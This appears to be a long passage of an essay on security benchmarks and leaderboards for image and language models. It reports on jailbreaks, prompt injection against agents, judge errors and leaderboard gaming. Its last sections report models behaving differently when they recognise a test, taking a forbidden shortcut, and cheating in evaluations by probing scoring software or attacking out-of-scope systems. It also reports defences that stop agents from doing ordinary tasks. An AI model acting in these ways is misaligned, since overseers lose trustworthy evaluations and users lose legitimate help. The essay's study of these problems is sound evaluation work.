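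The shared framework is a clearer gain. For the attacks with official code, the new programs total 9,549 lines, down from 22,714, because they share the code that sends requests and records answers. Maintainers can fix an error in the shared code once instead of in every attack. However, such an error would affect every attack, just as an error in a library shared by two leading verifiers affected both.

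### Agents that attack published defences

Jailbreak Foundry reproduces attacks that people have already invented. *AutoAdvExBench* gives agents the harder task of producing adversarial images that beat an image defence, using the defence's paper and code. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 from a self-study course, where the code is deliberately simple.

To collect the 51 defences, the team, which includes Carlini and Florian Tramèr, started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that describe clearly different defences and link to code. They then tried to run the code from each paper. Most of it still didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions, which left only 46 papers. The other defences aren't necessarily bad, but nobody can easily retest them, by hand or automatically.

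In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences and 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them but only 54% of the course defences, so anyone choosing an agent by its results on the course defences would have missed it. In the version published at the ICML conference later that year, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real ones.

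These numbers are old. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's page of attack logs, covers models up to Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025. Agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so 37% is best read as a minimum.

The figures have other limits. Other researchers had already published attacks that broke some of the defences, so a model might have seen those attacks in training. To test this, the team gave the agents the earlier attack papers, and the success rate hardly improved. That was reassuring for the models of the time, but a stronger model may make better use of what it has read. The team also warns that beating its version of a defence doesn't prove the defence fails, because that version may use poor settings or simplified code.

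Agents broke the course defences far more often than those in the other set. The course defences are real ideas from the literature, rewritten to be easy to analyse, so some of the difficulty of breaking the other set comes from untidy code rather than from the defences themselves. A ranking that required developers to submit clean code with a standard interface would remove that obstacle and make automatic attacks on new entries more practical.

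Agents can now invent attacks as well as copy and adapt them. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report in *Claudini* that agents improving on existing methods discovered new attack algorithms that outperformed all the earlier ones they tested.

### Cheaper updates and shorter-lived scores

All this mostly helps the people who maintain rankings. Agents could have a new attack running within an hour of publication, and could also carry out the six checks above, most of which need little judgement. The worst fault of the older lists was that nobody had time to add anything, and this looks much easier to fix than it did in 2024.

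But the same tools speed up the production of attacks. Suppose two important attacks appear each month and the maintainers add each one two months after it appears. The ranking is then missing about four attacks at any time. If automation raises the number to 20 a month and cuts the delay to a week, the ranking is missing about five, so it is no more complete even though the maintainers are working far faster. Each score also goes out of date sooner, because ten times as many attacks that could lower it appear each month.

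Writing the code is also only part of the work. To keep its scores comparable, a ranking of defences has to run each new attack on every model it lists, whereas an attacker needs only one method that works on one model. RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list has 99 models, and agents that write code faster don't reduce the computation needed to run an attack on all of them.

Jailbreak Foundry has not yet been shown to keep up with new attacks. Its newest attack comes from a December 2025 paper, seven months before the revised version of the study. Fang and colleagues leave to future work a system that adds attacks continuously and tests each release against earlier ones. They also note that a paper or its code could contain hidden instructions aimed at the agents that read it. A ranking that accepts attack code from strangers would need to isolate those agents before letting them work unsupervised.

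If writing attack code comes to take almost no effort, maintainers would do well to use the time they save to check the code. Readers can see from the list that an attack is missing, but models will appear to have been tested against a listed attack even if its code is faulty. The more attacks a ranking adds each month, the more easily a faulty one that finds nothing can go unnoticed.

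## Ranking language models and agents

Anyone can check an attack on an image classifier by measuring the change to the photograph and looking at the label the model gives. Neither check works for attacks on language models, whether they are jailbreaks (a user seeks something forbidden) or prompt injections (someone plants instructions in material the model reads). Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that use tools such as a mailbox or a command line.

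### No agreed limit on the attacker

RobustBench can rank image models at a perturbation limit of 8/255 because the size of a change to an image can be measured. Text has no agreed equivalent. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while adding a page of text may not change it. An attacker who writes the prompt can also usually write anything. Researchers therefore limit the attacker's effort, for example by capping the number of attempts or the length of the conversation, and each benchmark sets its own limit.

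The limit on the number of rounds can decide the result. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had three commercial models attack one another and themselves in 21 invented scenarios, such as a coding assistant that holds another user's password. They ran 945 battles of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker could read the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh every round. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of battles against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and in 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over all 15 rounds, the rates were 5.4%, 5.4% and 14.0%.

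Some of this increase could be luck, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. An attack with a 5% chance of working has a 54% chance of working at least once in 15 independent tries. Jain and colleagues checked this on three scenarios where attacks had often succeeded, using only Opus and GPT-5.4. Attackers won 18 of 60 battles when they could read the defender's replies and none of 36 when they couldn't. At least in these scenarios, adapting to the replies mattered far more than trying again.

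The tie between Opus and GPT-5.4 also hides a large difference. Each lost 17 of 315 battles, but nine of Opus's losses were in the password scenario, which GPT-5.4 lost only once. When the team reran that scenario 60 times per model, Opus leaked the password 30 times and GPT-5.4 six times. Someone choosing a model for a coding assistant would want to know this but could not learn it from the overall ranking.

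### How a judge's errors change the score

A judge has to decide whether a response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for particular text or actions, or another language model.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge has a 10% false-negative rate and a 5% false-positive rate. It correctly labels 90 of the successes but also labels 45 of the 900 failures as successes. The measured success rate is 135 in 1,000, or 13.5%, and a third of the reported successes are false.

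Now suppose the maintainers switch to a stricter judge, with a 1% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate:

| | True successes counted | Failures counted as successes | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 13.5% |
| Second judge | 80 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 8.9% |

The model and its responses are the same, but the model now appears about a third more secure. If a ranking's maintainers changed the judge between editions and rescored only the new entries, those entries would get the same unearned advantage over the old ones.

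With known error rates, the maintainers can correct the score:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

For the first judge, this gives (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 10%, which is the true rate. But the correction is sensitive to small mistakes in the judge's assumed error rates. If its false-positive rate were 8%, the same 13.5% would correspond to a true rate of 6.7%. Error rates can also differ between models, since a judge may misclassify answers that partly comply more often than flat refusals.

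False positives distort the measured attack success rate most when a model is secure. If only 20 of the 1,000 attacks truly succeed, the first judge detects 18 of them but also counts 49 failed attacks as successes. The measured rate is then 6.7% instead of 2%, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes are wrong. As models become more secure, a judge that was accurate enough to rank weak ones may no longer be able to distinguish between the best.

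A simple program judges attacks consistently, but attackers can exploit its rules. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, attackers had to get a promotional code into a support agent's reply. They presented the code as their own reference number, and the agent quoted it back. A check for the code alone gave success rates of up to 67%, although none of these replies did any harm. Across all 945 battles, a check of this kind counted 121 successes, of which four reviewers accepted only 78.

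The cruder check also changed the order. It counted 26 successful attacks on Opus and 35 on GPT-5.4, which would have put Opus ahead, whereas the two are level in the reviewed count. The nine-battle gap could be due to chance, but a published ranking would still have listed Opus above GPT-5.4.

Two judges can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injections against 19 models working through a command line. A language-model judge read the record of each run and counted an attack as successful if the injected text had influenced the agent's decisions or actions. By that measure, the average success rate was 19.6%. Programs that looked for evidence of the attack, such as a changed file, put it at 15.4%. An agent that started to follow the injected instruction but never finished could count as compromised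 for the first judge and not for the second.

### JailbreakBench's archive

Francesco Croce and Maksym Andriushchenko helped build both RobustBench and JailbreakBench, a public ranking of jailbreaks and defences. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis by another member of the JailbreakBench team, describes JailbreakBench's test set of 100 forbidden behaviours, ten in each of ten categories. The judge is Llama-3-70B, whose weights anyone can download.

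Robey also compared six possible judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. This is the right kind of test, but 100 examples are too few to estimate the error rates precisely. If half the examples were failed attacks, a measured false-positive rate of 5% could easily be off by several points, enough to make the correction above unreliable.

JailbreakBench fixes the settings that can change a score, such as the target model's standing instructions and the scoring method, to help keep results comparable. It also archives the prompts that each attack produced, so anyone who doubts a result can read them, run them again, and have a different judge score the responses. Outsiders can't check AttackBench's results this way because it stores how much each image was changed but not the altered images.

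The archive is less useful for testing new models, because attackers wrote the prompts with particular targets in mind. Jain and colleagues collected 46 attacks that had beaten one of their three models and replayed them against the other two. None worked on all three. A new model that withstands the whole archive may therefore have resisted only attacks tuned to other models. For the same reason, fixed attacks overstated the robustness of many of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested.

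The 2024 results are out of date as a guide to current models. The targets in Robey's thesis include Vicuna and Llama-2, both released in 2023. When Jain and colleagues ran the benchmark in April 2026, attack success rates were 6% for Opus 4.6, 0% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores can't be added to the 2024 ranking because the judge was GPT-4o instead of Llama-3-70B. The team also identified one of the six successes against Opus as a clear false positive, which accounted for a sixth of that model's score. On 85 of the 100 behaviours, no model failed.

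Users of JailbreakBench should therefore check the exact model version, the judge and the date of each result before comparing entries. Automated systems such as Jailbreak Foundry could supply newer attacks.

### When the order of a list decides the verdict

Even a perfect judge can't correct for a test program that accidentally influences the agent's behaviour. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) looked for this problem in Agent Security Bench (ASB), a fixed suite of attacks on agents. In each of the 400 cases they used, the agent has two legitimate tools and a third that belongs to the attacker. The third tool's description contains an injected instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool.

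Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight models on servers configured to give identical output every time, and confirmed that an exact rerun changed no verdicts. Then they changed only the hash seed, a number that Python normally picks at random when a program starts. This changed 14.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on average, and up to 17%. The model's overall success rate moved by no more than 5 points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

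The seed matters because ASB puts the tools in a Python set, whose order depends on the seed, and some models favour whichever tool comes first. Sorting the tools by name gives the same order every time, but it creates a bias by putting the attackers' tools first. Their names all begin with a capital letter, the legitimate tools' names begin with a lower-case letter, and computers normally sort capitals first. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 48.2% of the time with the list sorted and 29.5% with it reversed.

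The order of the tools also changed how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart when the tool list was reversed. When the list was sorted, Llama-3.1-8B appeared 12.6 points more vulnerable than Mistral-Nemo-12B, and two other pairs of models swapped places.

To fix this, Bounite and Iklassov shuffle the tools separately for each case, using a random key that the evaluator records, and average the results over several keys. Changing the hash seed then had no effect on any verdict. The success rate against Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over 12 keys, was 38.1%, which is between the rates for the two fixed orders.

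Bounite and Iklassov also propose a test that attributes a lower score to a defence only if the drop exceeds a margin with both seeds. The sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, lowered the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with the other. Changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it. The margin assumes the worst case, in which every change counts against the defence, so it is (59 + 44)/400 = 25.8 points. Neither drop exceeds this margin, so the defence fails the test.

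They applied this test to three defences on six models, and five of the 18 effects passed, none of them from the sandwich defence. A warning wrapped around the user's task lowered the success rate on three models. Markers around the task lowered it on one model but raised it on another, by 18.0 points with one seed and 20.5 with the other.

The margin is deliberately strict and can reject real improvements. Bounite and Iklassov later ran Llama-3.1-8B with and without the sandwich defence under the same eight random keys, using a design they had fixed in advance. The success rate was lower with the defence under every key, by 4.8 points on average. A ranking that used only the margin test would treat this defence like one that does nothing. Averaging over shared keys compares defences with modest effects better, although it takes 16 runs instead of two.

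### Agents that do nothing

A defence can also lower the attack success rate by stopping the agent from working. In the four cases where a defence passed the margin test by lowering the rate, between 35% and 69% of the attacks it stopped ended without the agent calling any tool. ASB counts these as failed attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the warning also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 50.5% to 17.0%.

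Doing less explains only part of the agents' improved safety. When Mistral-Nemo-12B still used a tool despite the warning, attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time, down from 32.8%. The headline rate combines this benefit with the effect of inaction, so a ranking should also report how often the agent acted and how many ordinary tasks it finished.

Technical failures can also look like security. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the server rejected all 400 requests because the models couldn't accept the format of ASB's messages. ASB reported an attack success rate of 0% for each run, which would have put the models at the top of any ranking. A less obvious case was Mistral-Nemo-12B with the markers, where the same kind of error blocked up to 71 of 400 requests. ASB reported a success rate of 30.0% with the markers and 30.5% without them, but among the 320 cases that reached the model in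 every run, the markers raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. Bounite and Iklassov propose a third verdict, inconclusive, for runs that fail in this way.

Judge models were also sensitive to the order of evidence. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven of them 98 actions that an agent had proposed, and each judge had to allow the action, block it or ask the user. Reordering the evidence changed the decisions of six judges on 17% to 91% of the actions. The seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. These judges were authorising actions rather than scoring attacks, but the maintainers of a ranking could easily run the same check on their own judge.

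ASB seems unusually exposed to the hash seed. In AgentDojo, an older suite of simulated tasks in applications such as email and banking, the seed affects what the agent sees in only 35 of 726 cases. Llama-3.1-8B's outcome changed in six of those 35. In a third suite, InjecAgent, the tools have a fixed order and the seed changed nothing.

### Hosted models

Bounite and Iklassov could isolate the effect of the hash seed because they ran the models themselves. Most people use commercial models through the provider's servers, where even an exact rerun may give a different result. When the two researchers repeated identical ASB runs on these servers, 13.8% of the verdicts changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. They couldn't tell whether the seed had any further effect. A ranking that runs each hosted model once doesn't reveal this variation.

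The model may also change between runs. According to Jain and colleagues, names such as "gpt-5.4" point to a dated version, and the provider may redirect the name to a newer one. A rise in the attack success rate could mean that attackers have improved, the provider has updated the model, or the judge has changed. To separate these explanations, the maintainers could rerun a small set of old attacks at regular intervals and have the same judge score the responses. If the results shift by more than the normal variation between repeated runs, the model has probably changed.

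Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can test it again. Researchers can later apply a better judge to saved transcripts, but they cannot try a new attack on the model. Jain and colleagues therefore published their transcripts and the period in which they used each model. They also ran part of their study on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that others can keep and retest.

New model versions come out so often that this problem is routine. Jain and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in April and May 2026, and by November Bounite and Iklassov were testing Gemini 4 Argon.

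### A competition with unseen scenarios

The 21 scenarios in *Adaptive Adversaries* were also the final test of an open competition in March and April 2026. Teams submitted attacking and defending programs, all built around gpt-oss-20b, so differences between entries came from the programs rather than the model. The teams first practised on ten development scenarios with a public leaderboard, in about 93,000 battles. The organisers then ran the submitted programs on the 21 held-back scenarios, in 18,422 battles.

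The development leaderboard predicted the final order only moderately well. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.555 for attackers and 0.677 for defenders. The top two attackers kept their places, but another fell from 5th to 20th and one rose from 18th to 5th.

Jain and colleagues attribute the changes to how the programs chose their attacks. Programs that worked through a fixed list tended to fall, while those that adjusted to the defender's replies tended to rise or hold steady. This explanation is plausible and fits the separate test in which attackers that couldn't read replies won nothing. However, the researchers found this pattern after seeing the results, and the categories are not very clear. For example, one of the programs that rose used a single prompt template and left the rest to the model.

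Chance also affected the ranking. Jain and colleagues compared each entry with a standard opponent in 42 battles, so each success rate is uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points either way. The best and worst entries clearly differed, with success rates of 50.0% and 9.5% for attackers, but entries next to each other in the ranking did not.

The practice rounds also helped the organisers by exposing mistakes in the programs that judged success, which the organisers corrected before the final. A fixed test suite can go years without anyone trying this hard to exploit mistakes in its scoring.

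The competition also had rules for the problems that Bounite and Iklassov found in ASB. A program that crashed forfeited the battle, but its opponent didn't get a win, according to Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane*. The organisers gave each defender some harmless tasks. If a defender refused them, the organisers replaced it with the team's last version that had passed, so nobody could win by refusing everything.

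### Fixed suites and live competitions

A fixed suite takes much less computing to run than a competition. Bounite and Iklassov needed 0.5 to 2.4 hours of GPU time for each run of ASB's 400 cases. Lambda, the cloud-computing company that ran the competition, used up to four high-end GPUs over 27 days, and a typical round took about ten hours, even though the model was small and each program faced only the ten best opponents. The organisers also had to pay for prizes and run code from 22 teams that had a reason to cheat.

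A fixed suite is also easier to repeat. With an open-weight model, the same settings and the same server, a researcher can often reproduce every verdict. Nobody can rerun the competition as it was, because the organisers published the results and battle records but withheld the teams' programs, since some of the attacks might work elsewhere. However, a fixed suite loses much of this advantage when the models are hosted. Bounite and Iklassov cite work by Haoxuan Jia and others in which up to 35% of the verdicts from a single AgentDojo run changed on a rerun.

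Competitions are better at finding new attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that they are also a better way to measure how defences will hold up against real adversaries, who keep looking for new methods and adapting them to their targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition in which participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections against agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30.

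Fixed suites fall behind partly because their attacks are too simple. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks. In 14 of them, a program searched for effective wording, but benchmarks and tests of defences still relied mainly on attacks written by hand. AgentDojo's standard attacks have this weakness, which helps explain why Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search did so much better on that benchmark.

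The tasks can also be too simple. Most of the suites that Wang and colleagues discuss give the agent complete instructions at the start. In practice, a user might ask an agent to set up a program by following its configuration file, so the agent has to follow some instructions in the file while ignoring malicious ones. A defence that blocks all instructions in files would do well on the usual tests but fail at this task. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on such tasks, none combined strong security with good performance and speed.

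*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. For example, a document might plant a false entry in an agent's long-term memory that affects an unrelated task weeks later. The 2026 competition couldn't have found such attacks either, because the organisers wiped the defender's memory after every request.

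Competition results also become outdated. Zou and colleagues turned attacks from their competition into a fixed benchmark, which made the attacks easy to reuse but meant they no longer adapted to new models.

As a compromise, Jain and colleagues' published software keeps the scenarios and rules fixed but has language models write new attacks for every battle. A battle can take 30 model calls, compared with one for a stored prompt, and the results depend on which models attack. Together, their three attackers found 1.4 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks on each defender as the best attacker found alone. A maintainer who adds a stronger attacker should therefore keep running an old one alongside it. If the old attacker's results on a defender stay the same while the new one's are higher, the attacks have improved and the defender probably hasn't changed.

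## Preventing gaming of the ranking

A high place on a public ranking can bring a researcher citations and a company customers, so entrants have a reason to raise their scores. This creates four problems, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others. A team that enters often enough will eventually get a lucky score. A team that knows the test can design its entry around it, as some developers did, perhaps unintentionally, when they tuned defences against AutoAttack. A company can test many versions and publish only the best result, or have one product tested and sell another. An entrant, or the model itself, can interfere with the program that calculates the score.

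### The best of many equal entries

Suppose 100 models each have a true accuracy of 50%, and a ranking tests them on 1,000 randomly chosen items. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so most of the models score between 47% and 53%. The highest of the 100 scores should be about 2.5 standard errors above the average, at 54%. If one team entered all 100 models and the ranking lists each team's best score, the team gains four points without improving any model.

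| Equally good entries | Expected gain of the best, 1,000 items | Expected gain of the best, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |

These figures assume that the entries make their mistakes independently, which versions of one model usually don't. If all 100 versions agree on 900 of the 1,000 items and differ at random only on the other 100, the best one gains about 1.3 points instead of four. That is still enough to change a model's rank on a list where neighbouring models are often less than a point apart.

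An entrant can score much higher by combining the results of many random submissions than by waiting for a lucky one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this as a boosting attack on competitions with hidden answers. The entrant submits many sets of random answers to the same yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. On 1,000 questions, 100 submissions should give a final score of about 57%, and 1,000 submissions about 71%. The entrant still knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions.

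### Revealing fewer scores

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives entrants less information. It compares each new entry's score with the same team's best published score. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the old score stays. With a margin of two points and a published score of 60%, an entry that scores 61.3% leaves the published score unchanged, while one that scores 62.6% appears as 62%.

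The boosting attack needs a separate score for every guess, and the Ladder mostly returns the same number. With a two-point margin, a team's score can rise only about 50 times between 0% and 100%, however many entries it submits. This limits how much the team can learn about the hidden answers. For k entries and n test items, Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows no faster than

(log k / n)^(1/3)

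If the leaderboard reveals every score, the error can grow like √(k/n). Provably, no method can do better than √(log k / n), which is far smaller when k is large.

The Ladder's guarantee holds even when entrants adapt each entry to all the earlier results, but it is loose at realistic sizes. For 100 entries on a test of 10,000 items, it puts the published best score within about 15 percentage points of the true best score with 95% probability, and changing the margin hardly helps. For 100 entries fixed in advance, a standard calculation gives two points. The Ladder did far better than its guarantee when Blum and Hardt tested it on 4,000 hidden labels with a version of the boosting attack tailored to it. The score rose no further than luck alone would explain.

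The guarantee also rests on conditions that a robustness ranking may not meet:

- *The test items are a random sample of the cases that matter.* Photographs from one data set are at best a random sample of that data set.
- *Each team has one account.* *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team with ten accounts calls for roughly ten times as many items. Blum and Hardt's stricter version applies the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of each team, which avoids this assumption.
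- *Entrants learn about the answers only through their scores.* The test photographs of CIFAR-10 and their labels are public, so a dishonest developer could simply train on them.

RobustBench, as it stands, does not meet the last condition, so it can't use the Ladder. A developer can privately run AutoAttack on as many models as the budget allows and submit only the best one. The maintainers would see that one entry and could not tell how many others were tested.

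### Whether reuse does much harm

People have reused ordinary test sets for years with surprisingly little damage to the rankings. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and others collected new test photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, but their order stayed largely the same. Rebecca Roelofs and others compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

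Blum and Hardt had seen the same thing in one Kaggle contest with 200 teams. When they replayed 1,785 entries through the Ladder, the order hardly changed. They suggest this is because people who use the test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Places near the top deserve little weight, because only two of the nine entries just below the leader differed from it significantly after a correction for the number of comparisons.

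Reusing the test photographs probably doesn't undermine robustness rankings either, since a model that resists AutoAttack on the old photographs should mostly resist it on new ones from the same source. But a robustness test also reuses the attack, and the reassuring studies don't help there. A defence that hides its gradients from AutoAttack will hide them on a million new photographs, so adding test items reduces sampling error without correcting the overestimate of robustness.

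Changing the attacks, by contrast, has changed the ranking of defences on RobustBench and broken language-model defences that looked strong against fixed attacks. New scenarios also changed the ranking of entries in Jain and colleagues' competition, though some of that change was due to chance.

So the evidence on reuse supports keeping the same test photographs for a long time. It gives no reason to keep the same attacks.

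### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over selective disclosure concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by general quality rather than robustness. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses against the others.

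*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of two million of these battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies were testing many unreleased versions at once and publishing only the score of the version they released. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested from January to March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 including versions on a separate ranking for models that read images. The paper found no academic lab doing the same.

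Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they disclose this. The researchers used Cohere's models for two experiments. In one, they entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. In the other, they entered two versions of a larger model that had performed similarly well in the company's own tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

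The two sides disagree about how much a company gains from testing multiple versions. Singh and colleagues' paper reports its simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In its reply, Arena, as the ranking's operators now call themselves, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and expects it to fade as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, objects that the simulation draws the versions' scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and that this choice determines the size of the simulated gain.

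A rough calculation supports the operators' position on the part of the gain that comes from luck. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the standard error of a model's win rate is 0.9 percentage points, or about six points on the usual scale for such scores. The luckiest of 50 identical versions should then gain about 14 points, which is equivalent to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%. Arena points out that the 17-point gap between the two identical copies is also within their margins of error.

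A company can make larger gains only by testing versions that really differ, and the operators regard finding the best version as part of a benchmark's purpose. That view is fair if a reader only wants to know which released model Arena's voters prefer. It is less reassuring for a reader who treats the score as a sign of general quality, because a company that chooses among 27 versions by their Arena scores will tend to pick the one that suits Arena's voters. The programmer Simon Willison also objected that the operators' first response did not address incentives. Publishing the withheld scores would have shown how often a company fails, as well as how good its successes are.

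Singh and colleagues also found signs of tuning to the test. They trained one model on ordinary data and another on a mixture in which 70% came from Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed test with prompts similar to Arena's, the first model won 23.5% of comparisons and the second won 49.9%. Arena responds that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to the live ranking. But many robustness benchmarks for language models are also fixed suites with an automated judge, so the experiment resembles them more closely than it resembles the live ranking.

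The researchers asked the operators to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to allow perhaps three versions in testing at once. The operators replied with a milder remedy. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Under the policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks any previously tested model's score as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive. Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately.

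New votes remove a lead that came from luck, but slowly if the operators add them to the old votes. A lucky lead of 14 points after 3,000 votes would still be about seven points after another 3,000. Scoring the released model on the new votes alone would remove the lead at once.

A robustness ranking that copied these rules would have a harder problem, because the version with the lowest attack success rate out of 27 may just be the one whose weaknesses these attacks miss. Rerunning the same attacks wouldn't reveal those weaknesses.

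### The antivirus product that customers didn't get

Antivirus companies have had their products publicly tested for much longer than AI companies have. In 2015, three testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, withdrew all the certifications they had given Qihoo 360 that year. Qihoo's product could use several detection engines. According to Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every copy the company submitted had Bitdefender's engine switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off. Ordinary users got Qihoo's engine on and Bitdefender's off by default. The laboratories said in a joint statement, which The Register (2015) quotes, that this default would give users "a considerably lower level of protection" and more false alarms.

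Customers could have produced the tested configuration by changing the settings themselves, but the laboratories insisted on default settings because most people never change them.

Qihoo denied supplying a different version and said it would leave the three laboratories' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It also accused two rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of manipulating tests. But the laboratories said in a statement, quoted in Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat*, that after several requests "it was eventually confirmed" that the tested and default configurations differed.

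Later results suggest how much such a switch can change a product's score. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* page has two October 2017 entries for the same product. It scored 1 for protection with its default engine, and it scored 4 and was certified with the Avira and Bitdefender engines. Listing both configurations by name was a good solution because readers could look up the one they had.

AI rankings can have the same problem. A model's provider could add a stronger filter for the tester's account, or leave a defence out of the released version because it is slow. Singh and colleagues noted that there was no guarantee that the version listed on Chatbot Arena matched the public one. Under the 2026 policy, a provider that wants a score at an early public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and the operators remove a model if they find a difference.

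A better safeguard than a written promise is to buy access as an ordinary customer, without telling the provider, and repeat part of the test. Operators should also be careful where they get the product, because the antivirus laboratories found the altered versions even on parts of Qihoo's websites that seemed to be public.

### Models that recognise a test

Qihoo's engineers had to decide what to send to the laboratories, but a language model may behave differently in a test without anyone deciding that it should, just because the test looks like a test.

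The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this when it tests models before release. The institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

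A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic has published figures that come closer to measuring how often models do act on it. Its investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a judge model then assessed whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. These figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, which is what someone reading a score most needs to know.

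*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative. The sentence was chosen because it seemed the most telling of several tried earlier, so a typical hint may have a smaller effect.

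Even a modest change in behavior when an agent suspects a test could reorder a ranking. Suppose an agent follows 5% of prompt injections when it suspects a test and 15% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of benchmark runs, its attack success rate on the benchmark is 5.4%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real tasks, its attack success rate there is 14%. Another agent that follows 8% of injections everywhere would rank lower on the benchmark but be safer in real use.

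Operators can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running a sample of tasks with and without an obvious sign of testing and publishing the difference in scores. A large difference is a warning that the score may not hold in real use. A small difference is weaker evidence that it will hold, because a model that recognises the test in both conditions will also behave the same in both. Using tasks copied from real use would help, but a well-known benchmark is hard to disguise for long.

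### Agents that go after the scoring

An image classifier only returns labels, but an agent with a command line and internet access can search for the answers or attack the scoring computer.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in tests of hacking ability, where a model must find a hidden string of characters by permitted means. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried a forbidden method, commonly looking up solutions online, attacking a system outside the task, or probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI thinks training methods matter more than capability alone.

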